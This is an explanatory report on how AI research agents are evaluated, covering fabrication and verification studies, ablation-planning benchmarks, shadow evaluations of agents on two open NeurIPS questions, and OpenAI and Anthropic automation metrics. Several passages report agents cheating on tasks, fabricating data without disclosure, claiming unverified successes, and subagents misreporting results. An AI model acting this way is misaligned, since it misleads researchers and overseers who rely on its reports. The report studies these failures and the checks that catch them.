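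Counting cheating attempts as failures probably underestimates the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it never did. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most here. METR considers none of the three resulting figures a robust measurement. It also notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate depends partly on the test.

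### Remedies and how much they caught

Instructions have had mixed results. Forbidding fabrication did not stop it in MLR-Bench. When Yang and colleagues removed the parts of their prompt that pressed the model to complete the task, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. The models generated synthetic data just as often, but usually disclosed it. This is a big improvement for little effort, because a reader who knows that the data are synthetic can ignore the result.

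Compulsory checks don't rely on the agent's cooperation. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an agent guided only by a prompt that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, none of which verification confirmed. Claimed and verified successes matched once a system called EviBound enforced verification steps in code. More experiments didn't necessarily work, since blocking a false claim doesn't fix the run behind it. Mandatory reruns have a similar effect. When METR retested results on the NanoGPT speedrun, the apparent progress of two of the six models disappeared.

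An auditor detects faults much more accurately with access to logs and code. Luo and colleagues asked a language model whether a paper contained one of their four faults. It was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports 53.7% and 81.5% for what seems to be a later version of this audit.

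Even 81.5% would produce many false alarms if faults were rare. Suppose that 10% of papers are faulty and that the auditor is right 81.5% of the time about both faulty and sound papers. The share of its warnings that are correct is then

(0.1 × 0.815) ÷ (0.1 × 0.815 + 0.9 × 0.185) ≈ 0.33

Two warnings in three would be wrong, so a person would still have to follow up each one.

AI reviewers that see only the paper can make the problem worse. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers designed to fool them. Judges with full access can also disagree with each other. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions from *Into the Unknown*, it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6.

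They also built a simple program that traces numbers without using a language model. Searching the files for a reported number accepts 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones, so the program also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the results file, and checks that slightly different numbers don't match equally well. It certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those were correct. Most of the results it didn't certify were also correct, so a missing certificate is a reason to look further, not evidence of a false claim. Given the same evidence, Opus 5.5 accepted nearly all the correct results but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones. Among results not used to tune the program, the two methods agreed on 52, of which 51 were correct.

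An engineer needs a test with a known answer to check that a run was sound, because tracing a number to its run shows only where the number came from. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes how agents rewrote a statistics package called bayesm to run 2 to 20 times faster. The output looked plausible, and tests that compared results missed a bug in the calculation. Researchers found the bug by running the program on thousands of synthetic datasets with known correct results. An engineer evaluating a new training method can do something similar by comparing the old method with itself, using different seeds. If this shows a clear gain, the comparison is flawed.

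## Choosing informative experiments and ablations

An experiment is informative if at least one of its possible results would change what the engineer does next. Otherwise it wastes compute, even if the run has no faults.

### What an experiment is worth

Suppose an engineer adds a memory module to a model and accuracy rises by two points. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The module's design may be responsible. Or the module may help only because it adds parameters, in which case a plain layer of the same size would do as well. The engineer thinks there is a 60% chance that the design matters. Developing the module further would gain $10,000 if it does and lose $5,000 if only the size matters, so without another experiment, development is worth on average

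0.6 × $10,000 − 0.4 × $5,000 = $4,000

The engineer can afford one of two ablations, which cost the same. Removing the module should lower accuracy by two points under either explanation, so the result can't help the engineer choose between them. Replacing the module with a plain layer of the same size should lower accuracy only if the design matters. If noise makes this replacement test give the wrong answer 10% of the time, the possible results are:

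| Accuracy after the replacement | Probability | Chance that the design matters | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 58% | 93% | Develop the module |
| Stays the same | 42% | 14% | Drop it |

An engineer who follows the result will gain on average

0.54 × $10,000 − 0.04 × $5,000 = $5,200

The replacement test is therefore worth $1,200, and the engineer should run it if it costs less than that. The engineer should not pay for the removal test, because it is worth nothing.

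These values depend on what the engineer already believes. If the engineer were 95% sure of the design explanation, an unfavourable result would still leave it 68% likely, and developing the module would still be the better decision, so the replacement test would be worthless too. But removing the module would be useful if the engineer had changed several things at once and suspected that the gain came from something else.

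### Ablation plans by agents, authors and reviewers

Abramovich and Chechik (2025), in *AblationBench*, tested whether language models plan the same ablations as researchers. In the author task, a model reads a paper up to the end of its method section and proposes up to five ablations. The answer key covers 83 papers and lists the 230 ablations their authors ran. In the reviewer task, the model reads a full conference submission and proposes two missing ablations, which a judge compares with the reviewers' requests.

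In the author task, a proposal matches if it targets the same part of the method and makes a similar kind of change. Precision is the share of proposals that match, recall is the share of the answer key that the model finds, and F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best model, GPT-5.4, found 45% of the ablations on average over the two tasks, with an F1 of 0.35. Running it as an agent that could open files and work in steps did not raise its F1. Ten doctoral students did the author task on one paper each and scored 0.66, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4. Their precision was 1.82 times as high. Some of that lead probably comes from the students knowing when to stop, since the models tended to propose a fixed number of ablations and the average paper had only 3.7. The students picked their papers from a list of 15, so they may have chosen familiar ones.

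Models seldom seem to lose points for good ideas that the authors never had. On a smaller set of papers, Abramovich and Chechik examined 105 of GPT-5.4's proposals and found that 58 matched the answer key and only 7 others were valuable.

The models were much better at proposing to remove a component than at proposing a suitable replacement. In the memory module example, the ablation is useful only if the module is replaced rather than removed. The modifications the models did suggest often varied a numerical setting. For a paper on pretraining networks that process graphs, Llama 3.1 405B proposed removing the whole pretraining stage, which could not show which part of that stage had helped.

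Agents seem to have learned to run ablations routinely. In the ten-week project in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, the agent almost always ablated the new component after a success, without being prompted. But running ablations routinely does not mean an agent chooses the ones that could overturn its results.

*AbGen* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the choice easier by telling the model which component to study. The model also received the source paper's main results and had to design the experiment. Experts rated the designs from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

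| Designer | Importance | Faithfulness to the paper's set-up | Soundness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.65 | 4.93 | 4.83 | 4.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, the best model | 4.23 | 4.00 | 4.11 | 4.11 |

The gap is widest in faithfulness, so when someone else picks the component, models lose most of their points on details, such as a baseline that contradicts the paper. These mistakes are fairly easy to fix. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to 50 words of expert feedback on each of 20 poor designs it had written, average soundness rose from 2.0 to 4.6. The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes.

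Automatic judges are much more reliable at matching proposals to an answer key than at rating quality. In AblationBench, three models vote on each match, and their agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, is 0.62. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, so if chance alone would produce 50% agreement, 0.62 means about 81%. That is enough to tell a strong planner from a weak one, but not to rank two models whose F1 scores differ by 0.01. In AbGen, the automatic judge gave the experts and DeepSeek-R1 nearly identical scores, although human raters saw a clear difference. The best of 14 judge models correlated at only 0.31 with human ratings of overall quality.

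Neither benchmark measures the value of an experiment directly. Authors run some ablations because reviewers expect them, and a published ablation may never have changed anyone's plans. A better test would use records of what a research team believed before each experiment and what the team did afterwards, then have an agent choose from the options the team had.

### Novel proposals and proposals that work

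In *MLRC-Bench*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) had agents propose and implement methods for seven competitions from machine learning conferences. The problems included merging language models and making a model forget some of its training data. Scores are scaled so that the organisers' baseline gets 0 and the top human entry gets 100.

The best agent, which ran on an experimental Gemini model, averaged 9.3 across its best of eight attempts on each task. Most of this came from rainfall prediction, where it scored 43.1, and it averaged 3.7 on the other six tasks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that agents did well on rainfall prediction because similar solutions are easy to find online. Most human contestants also fall short of the top entry. The agents had only five hours per attempt on most tasks, and these models are now far behind the frontier.

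Zhang and colleagues then had OpenAI's o1 rate how innovative each solution was. The ratings had almost no correlation with actual performance (−0.06). Bad code may explain part of this, since a good idea scores badly when the program is broken, and the Gemini agent fixed only 17.2% of the errors that came up when it ran its programs.

To remove that problem, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, had people carry out the ideas. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea about prompting language models, written either by a human expert or by an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts had already rated the ideas as proposals. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on their projects and could change experimental details but not the core method. Different reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, then graded the finished projects.

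| Rating (1–10) | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | Model ideas before | Model ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas were initially rated higher than the human ideas on every measure, but ended up lower on all of them. Their larger drop in ratings is statistically significant, but the final gap is not significant when each idea counts as one data point. The study is therefore good evidence that this model's proposals looked better than they were, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better in the end.

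Poor execution probably does not explain the drop. Reviewers rated the code equally good in both groups, and about equally faithful to the original idea. Six of the model's proposals were carried out without the expensive human-rater study that had been part of their appeal, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. Si and colleagues instead attribute the drop to the information reviewers had. Reviewers of a proposal often assumed that the method would work, while reviewers of a finished project could see its results and noticed missing baselines and high computing costs.

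Experts' ratings of a proposal were also mostly a poor guide to how the finished project would do. Choosing experiments is hard for people too, and a benchmark that scores ideas without running them has the same problem. However, all the ideas were about prompting, and experts may be better at judging changes to a training program.

### Why agents favour small changes

Agents that choose their own experiments mostly make minor adjustments. *AutoRSE* (2026) classifies agents' attempts to improve recommendation systems. Combining the predictions of several models made up 59.0% of the experiments and parameter tuning 26.2%, while only 8.3% substantively changed the algorithm. With the same model, GPT-5.5, one scaffold mostly tuned parameters and another mostly combined models, but engineering adjustments made up over 80% of the experiments for every pairing of model and scaffold.

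These percentages would be more informative alongside figures for people, who also tune parameters a lot. But one NanoGPT speedrun contributor told METR that he mostly inspected the model's weights for anomalies, such as a weight that had gone to zero, then formed a hypothesis and tested it, while GPT-5.5's roughly 650 variants on the same speedrun were largely permutations of a few settings.

One possible explanation is that agents respond sensibly to an immediate score. Suppose a tuning run takes one GPU-hour and has a 50% chance of a 0.2% gain, while a new architecture takes ten GPU-hours and has a 5% chance of a 3% gain. Tuning then gains an average of 0.1% per GPU-hour, compared with 0.015% for the architecture. A sensible agent would tune first and switch to the architecture when fewer than about one in 13 tuning runs succeeded.

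Training on short tasks could also produce the habit. An idea that always gains 1% has a higher average reward than one with a 5% chance of gaining 10%, but someone who could try 100 ideas of the second kind would almost certainly get a 10% gain. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), models trained with experimental results as the reward converged on simple ideas, and their average result improved but their best did not. Such training can therefore narrow a model's choices, but this result doesn't show that it did so in the commercial models.

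Or agents may simply be bad at judging which larger changes are worth trying. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate scores | Give credit only for gains too large to reach by tuning | The same agent tries larger changes |
| Training on short tasks | Compare one model before and after such training | The trained version proposes smaller changes |
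| Weak judgement of value | Ask the agent to rank larger changes whose results it hasn't seen | Its ranking is little better than chance |

The existing evidence suggests that immediate scores only partly explain why agents favour tuning numerical settings. METR noticed that agents became slightly more ambitious when they could run experiments in parallel, as one would expect if waiting for results had held them back. But Claude Opus 4.8 swept dozens of settings after the last change it adopted, when a sensible agent would have switched to something else. The models in AblationBench also tended towards numerical settings, although they ran no experiments and had no score to improve.

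That leaves training and judgement, which are hard to separate because narrow training could itself cause poor judgement. *AutoRL* (2026) describes agents that supervise and improve reinforcement learning runs. These agents did explore changes to the learning rule, but adopted none of them. The 20 plans they adopted were ten repairs to grading or data, nine parameter adjustments and one extension of the reward. The larger ideas may have been bad, or the agents may have given up on them too early.

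### When cheap experiments can replace good choices

A team that can run thousands of experiments may not need to choose them well. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), agents ran 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam video over 27 days on 16 H100s, or about one GPU-hour per experiment.

Suppose that 1% of a poor chooser's experiments lead to a real advance, compared with 10% of a good chooser's. With a budget of 10,000 GPU-hours, their chances of at least one advance are:

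| GPU-hours per experiment | Experiments | Poor chooser | Good chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 30 | 333 | 96% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 3% | 27% |

Choosing experiments well makes little difference in the top two rows but a very large difference in the bottom two. The reply therefore works when each experiment uses little of the budget, provided that the score can distinguish real improvements from noise and the agent sometimes tries the right kind of experiment.

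Experiments are often quick to run only because the model is small, and their results, like speedrun records, may not carry over to a large one. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, some training settings helped a model with 5.8 million parameters on one set of images but hurt a model with 22 million on a harder set, and others did the reverse. An agent could run a thousand experiments on the small model and still choose the wrong setting for the large one. Two runs of the large model, one with the setting and one without, would be more informative.

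## Open-ended questions under a time and compute budget

An agent working on an open-ended question has to choose its experiments well and decide when its answer is good enough. Kirgis and colleagues tested both skills in mid-2026 with two shadow evaluations. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and the researchers who wrote them acted as reviewers.

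### Two unpublished questions

One question was about the personas of language models, meaning stable patterns of behaviour such as formality or caution. The agent had to find out whether one can split a persona into separate traits and control each trait by changing the model's weights (its trained parameters).

The other question concerned TabPFN, a model that reads some labelled rows of a table and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. Suppose a hospital uses it to predict which patients will need intensive care. If the hospital starts admitting much older patients, the predictions may get worse, but nobody will know until the outcomes come in. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy has dropped, but not when the patients have changed and the predictions are still good. The alarm also had to use a property of this kind of model that ordinary classifiers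 lack.

Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had a virtual machine, internet access, $3,000 of credit for model usage, separate credit for GPUs, and five days, which Kirgis and colleagues later extended to six. The agents could delegate work to subagents, which are other instances of the model with their own instructions. One subagent acted as a reviewer and saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. The agents also had instructions to send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. The researchers who wrote the original papers worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set budgets they considered sufficient.

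### Six days on the TabPFN question

The TabPFN agent started well. Its literature review impressed the authors, and its first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The agent looked for signs of trouble inside the model, for example by examining which labelled rows the model attended to when it made a prediction.

The agent considered and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours. It used real tables but mostly introduced the changes in the data on its own, for instance by moving every class label up by one. It used tables with naturally occurring changes only at the end, to support conclusions it had already drawn. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to argue that no alarm of the requested kind could exist, and it never reversed that decision.

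Six failures are weak evidence for such a broad claim. Viet Nguyen, the original paper's lead author, called the claim "a huge leap" in his review, and the agent's own reviewer had made the same objection. Another main finding, that an alarm can't detect a change that affects only the labels, hardly needed experiments. The alarm receives new rows without their labels, so its input looks the same as before when only the labels change.

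The engineering went much better. The agent traced repeated crashes on four rented GPU machines to a missing directory and fixed the problem. When a test on a second model seemed to overturn its negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

The agent then put its draft through ten rounds of AI review and revision, and every round ended in a "Weak Reject". It narrowed its claims and added caveats in response, then declared the work finished with three and a half hours left. Kirgis and colleagues gave it another day, but it received one more "Weak Reject" and submitted the final version two hours early, with about $1,770 unspent.

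The paper offered an alarm for harmful changes that used only the model's predictions. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a harmful change above a harmless one, was 0.76 on artificial changes and 0.60 on real ones. Guessing would give 0.50. Nguyen also thought the method was either identical to one published method or part of another.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1–4) | 2 | 1 |
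| Clarity (1–4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (1–4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (1–4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (1–6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (1–5) | 4 | 5 |

The Personas agent made similar mistakes. It planned about 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but settled on the first method after five hours because the early results looked positive. Much later, it gave a rival method the same training budget, and the result overturned its main claim. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the paper, found that the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied and hadn't justified its small training sets. But he credited one finding, that training a model on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misaligned more broadly.

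Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review. The main agents were honest about their results. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agents had instructions to check the subagents' work and caught all five cases.

### Unspent money and abandoned ideas

The TabPFN agent used about 40% of its model credit and the Personas agent just over a third, although their instructions encouraged them to use the rest. Both could check their remaining money, GPU credit and time at any point, and according to the logs they did so often, so a lack of information can't explain the unspent credit.

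Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents don't know how much they can do in an hour. Models learn from text written by people, who can't read and edit a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon. The Personas agent's plan fits this explanation. If it expected 42 hours of work and finished in five, it had 37 hours left to try the other two methods or repeat the first on better data. Instead, it treated the stage as complete.

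The researchers had seen agents commit too early in pilot runs, so they had barred agents from starting to write in the first 48 hours. But a subagent could waive this rule if it judged the exploration sufficient, which in effect let the model exempt itself.

Money left over is useful only if the agent is willing to return to ideas it has dropped. Suppose an agent has six ideas, each with a 20% chance of being good. A quick test on artificial data recognises a good idea 40% of the time and never passes a bad one. (These figures are invented.) An idea that fails the quick test still has a chance of being good of

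(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8) ≈ 0.13

If all six fail, the chance that at least one of them is good is

1 − (1 − 0.13)⁶ ≈ 0.57

A careful test that recognises 90% of good ideas would then have about a 53% chance of finding at least one, so the agent should spend its remaining money on retesting. But if it never reopens rejected ideas, it will use extra time only to polish the paper, and if it stops early, it won't retest them even if it is willing to. Correcting one of these habits would therefore achieve little without correcting the other.

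With the extra day, the Personas agent ran a nine-hour trial of a new method on three A100 GPUs. The trial failed, and the agent stopped there. The TabPFN agent kept its existing approach.

OpenClaw allowed either agent to start fresh by giving the question to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, and both agents routinely used subagents for other work. The study's coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or were unable to abandon their early beliefs. The instructions may have contributed by making a negative paper an attractive option, because the agents had to write a paper and had no way to report that they had no answer worth publishing.

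Kirgis and colleagues reran the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. If the agent stopped with budget left, a loop got a new AI review and restarted it. This agent had the opposite budget problem, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of that time trying hypotheses and started scaling up a candidate only when most of the money was gone, which left a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

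This run improved on the first in one way, because the agent found and used a dataset with real changes. But its experiments were still too small, and its paper offered nothing new. Kirgis and colleagues give no score from Nguyen for this paper, so the comparison between the runs is their own judgement. It suggests that keeping an agent from stopping early is not enough to produce good research.

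Agents often stopped early in the first MLE-bench and PaperBench tests, and other researchers still have to prevent this. According to a note on the leaderboard of PostTrainBench, a test in which agents train small language models, someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time ran out. Lee and colleagues set no time limit on their 15 scientific follow-ups, but found in early experiments that agents often ended a session without a complete submission. So they relaunched each agent whenever it stopped and had it assess the state of its work. Relaunching is a simple remedy for early stopping, but most of the submissions still failed the integrity check.

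A scaffold can also make it routine to undo failed ideas. In the ten-week project described in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, the agent saved each accepted hypothesis as a separate version of the code. It removed rejected hypotheses from the code but kept them in a log. It submitted about 150 jobs and used about 2,400 GPU-hours, or about 16 per job. This method works well for single changes that either raise a score or don't. The shadow agents could also undo single changes, but they had difficulty recognising that a whole approach had failed, which no individual run could show.

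### How much the two rejections prove

Two cases can't show how often agents fail at this kind of work. Even if agents could write an acceptable paper on half of all such questions, they would fail on two out of two a quarter of the time. The logs are better evidence than the number of failures, because the same faults appeared on both questions and with a second model.

Kirgis and colleagues also asked twelve collaborators for predictions before the runs. The median estimate was a 30% chance of at least a weak accept, so the rejections were not very surprising. The agents' engineering was more surprising, since nine of the eleven who answered had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

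Nguyen and Africa were far from neutral reviewers. They knew that an AI had written the papers, had spent months on their own answers, and were coauthors of the study. In a side comment that he would have left out of a real review, Africa remarked that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". This is a fair complaint from someone who wants help with his own project, but an outside reviewer might have judged the paper more on its own terms.

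Still, bias is unlikely to explain the rejections. The AI reviewers had no rival paper to defend, and they raised many of the same objections. This doesn't show that AI reviewers are good judges of research, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record on two bad papers. The most lenient of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight.

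*ResearchGym* avoids reviewer bias by withholding the methods of five published papers and scoring agents on the papers' own metrics. But these metrics give the agent a number to improve, which an open-ended question lacks. Later models may also have been trained on the papers.

A more serious weakness is that no person was given the same six days. The original studies took months and used far more GPU time. Kirgis and colleagues reply that they set only one question from each paper, that the agents left resources unused, and that the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments rather than their number. These are good reasons to think the agents would not have done much better with a month, but they don't show how a doctoral student would have done in six days. A student working ten hours a day would have 60 hours and might well end up with a small negative result too. To find out, someone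 would have to give students the same questions and budgets and have outside experts review all the papers blind.

The scaffold may also have held the agents back. A bug in OpenClaw crashed the TabPFN agent's session 14 times and the Personas agent's five times, and each restart erased part of the agent's working memory. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered, since both papers were bad, but two runs are too few to detect a moderate effect. A reader of the essay by AI as Normal Technology suggested that the ability to budget time may depend especially on the scaffold. The team plans further runs with better scaffolds and newer models. It could not test Claude Fable 5 as the research agent, because Anthropic deliberately limits that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

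### 936 studies on alphaXiv

A much larger experiment, which ended in November 2026, had a more favourable result. Over 12 weeks, agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies on alphaXiv, a platform for discussing preprints (papers not yet peer-reviewed). People set the general directions and budgets, and the agents formed hypotheses, ran computational experiments and criticised one another's work. One laboratory started a journal with agents as authors, editors and reviewers. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports how two AI judges rated 202 of the agents' papers and comparable human preprints without knowing which were which.

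| Criterion (out of 10) | Agents' papers | Human preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Fit between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

These ratings conflict less with the shadow evaluations than they seem to. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper for its honesty and its thorough account of its limitations, but gave it the lowest possible score. Modest claims with many caveats are easy to support, so a paper like that could rate very highly on how well its evidence supports its claims and still not be worth publishing.

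The alphaXiv agents could also choose what to study within their laboratory's general direction. They often picked familiar topics and small variations on existing tests, and small questions are easier to study with a clean experiment. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites earlier evidence that agents explore a narrower range of questions than people do. The shadow agents, by contrast, had to answer a question that other researchers considered important.

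The choice of judges probably matters as well, since AbGen's automatic judge missed a gap that human raters saw. In the alphaXiv results, checks of important criticisms against the code and data reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, according to TTXVN's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), a Vietnamese news agency's account. The account does not make clear whether the papers or their critics had been wrong. Either many studies that read well had false conclusions, or about half of the critics' important objections failed when someone reran the code. In both cases, an AI judge's opinion of a paper is a poor substitute for rerunning its experiments.

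It is also uncertain how much humans contributed, because each laboratory self-reported how much its staff had intervened. People then had to sort through the papers to decide which results deserved attention, and the ratings don't account for that work.

The lower scores for novelty are easier to believe, since human reviewers reached a similar verdict. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), reviewers who didn't know the source rated agents' research proposals below human papers from 2026 on most criteria. On alphaXiv the average gap in novelty was only 0.4 points, but an average over 202 papers doesn't show how agents' most original work compares with people's.

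## What AI developers report about agents working beside their researchers

The agents in the shadow evaluations worked alone for six days. At AI companies, agents mostly do parts of a project that a researcher directs, and OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish figures on how well this works. Their measures differ a lot from benchmark scores. For RE-Bench, METR chose the tasks in advance, wrote programs to score them and had people do the same tasks. Company researchers give an agent whatever they need done that day, and normally nobody repeats the task without the agent, so the company has to estimate afterwards whether the agent succeeded and how long a person would have taken.

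These reports have the advantage of covering real tasks. A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that has just come up, and nobody has simplified the problem to make it easy to score. But no experimenter controls which tasks are included, and outsiders can't inspect them.

### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses an AI agent as a classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It groups the tasks by how long they would probably take a person. In a November update under the same main title, OpenAI reported that the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

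These rates leave out tasks that agents finished with human help. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If that was also true in March, agents with some human help were finishing more than 26% of these tasks, compared with the 13% they finished alone. The higher figure is the relevant one for a researcher who doesn't mind correcting the agent once or twice.

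OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement is compatible with a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks, because the definition allows for human direction and sets no minimum success rate.

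The September success rates leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the classifier can't determine the outcome of 30 out of 100 tasks, and 46% of the other 70 succeeded, the success rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The estimates of human hours are another source of error. On the speedrun, contributors remembered 1.58 times as much work as Claude had estimated. With an error of that size, a task that OpenAI counts as three hours would take almost five and belong in the longer group. A constant error of this kind wouldn't create a rise between March and October, though, so the trend is more reliable than the levels.

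### Success by type of work

To see what researchers use agents for, OpenAI sorts the agents' output with a breakdown of AI research and development by Epoch AI. Epoch modelled it on O\*NET, a long-established system for classifying all kinds of work. It has six phases:

1. **Decide** what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
2. **Design** research ideas and engineering specifications.
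3. **Build** code and datasets.
4. **Run** training, evaluations, hardware and the systems that serve models to users.
5. **Analyze** experiments, models, deployments and outside work.
6. **Communicate** findings, feedback, status and decisions.

The November success rates vary widely between types of work. Some of the rates come from OpenAI's summary, and others come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

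| Type of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication, as a whole | 69% |
| Analysis, as a whole | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs finished models and delivers their answers. The 25% is surprising given the agents' results on GPU kernels, which also make models run fast. However, a kernel task comes with a slow but correct version of the code and a timer. Serving code has to work with many other programs, and an agent may not find out that it has broken a requirement until an engineer reads its work.

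The 79% for monitoring is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs had problems. If nine training runs in ten are healthy, an agent that reports every run as healthy will be right 90% of the time and never catch a failure. The engineer needs to know how many of the bad runs the agent noticed and how often it raised a false alarm.

High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of agents' output in the September report. But OpenAI measured output in tokens, and a one-paragraph decision to abandon a project uses far fewer tokens than the project's code, which may run to thousands of lines. So a low share of tokens is weak evidence that agents had little influence on decisions.

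### Who had the ideas for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the core ideas behind two recent models came from. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports their answers. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pretraining researchers credited people with all the ideas they considered central and said models had helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

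For both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named. This may be a real difference between the fields, or the groups may have used agents differently. Credit is also hard to assign from memory. A researcher who picks one of an agent's twenty suggestions and rewrites it could honestly describe the result as a human idea or a joint one.

Staff generally still think they are better than agents at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. This fits the results of the shadow evaluations, where the agents did the engineering well but chose their experiments badly. One pretraining researcher claimed to know better than the agents which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

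### When the tasks change along with the agents

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If so, the success rate can move without any change in what the agents can do. Imagine that all two-to-four-hour tasks are either easy or hard (the figures are invented):

| Situation | Share of easy tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall success |
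|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent, mostly hard tasks | 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| Same agent, more easy tasks | 43% | 80% | 20% | 46% |
| Original agent, mostly easy tasks | 70% | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Better agent, mostly hard tasks | 20% | 90% | 35% | 46% |

In the first two rows, the overall rate doubles, as OpenAI's did, though the agent hasn't improved at all. In the last two rows, the agent has improved at both kinds of task, but its overall rate falls from 62% to 46% because researchers now trust it with harder work.

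OpenAI shows signs of both effects. The September report describes notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs, the two types of work with the highest success rates in November. That growth would push the overall rate up. But researchers also increasingly delegated higher-level and longer tasks, which would push it down. Grouping tasks by length removes some of the second effect, but two three-hour tasks can still differ a lot in difficulty.

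OpenAI could measure the change within each type of task and average those changes using March's mix of tasks. This would still miss changes in difficulty within a type, since researchers may also have started delegating easier monitoring jobs. A better method is to store a sample of the March tasks, along with the code as it was then, and give them to the October agent. Without such a comparison, we can't say how much of the doubling comes from better agents. A good part of it probably does, because in this example easy tasks would have to rise from 5% to 43% of the total to explain all of it.

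### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put this share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. As Infobae explains, Claude leads a task if it can complete most of the work from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured tasks fully autonomously.

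A threshold like this can make gradual progress look sudden. If Claude could do 45% of a typical task in February and 55% in August, many tasks would cross the "most" threshold between those dates, even though researchers would notice only a modest difference. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. A model might systematically overrate what Claude can do, and a newer model might apply the definition differently from an older one. Researchers could measure any such errors by rating a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's ratings.

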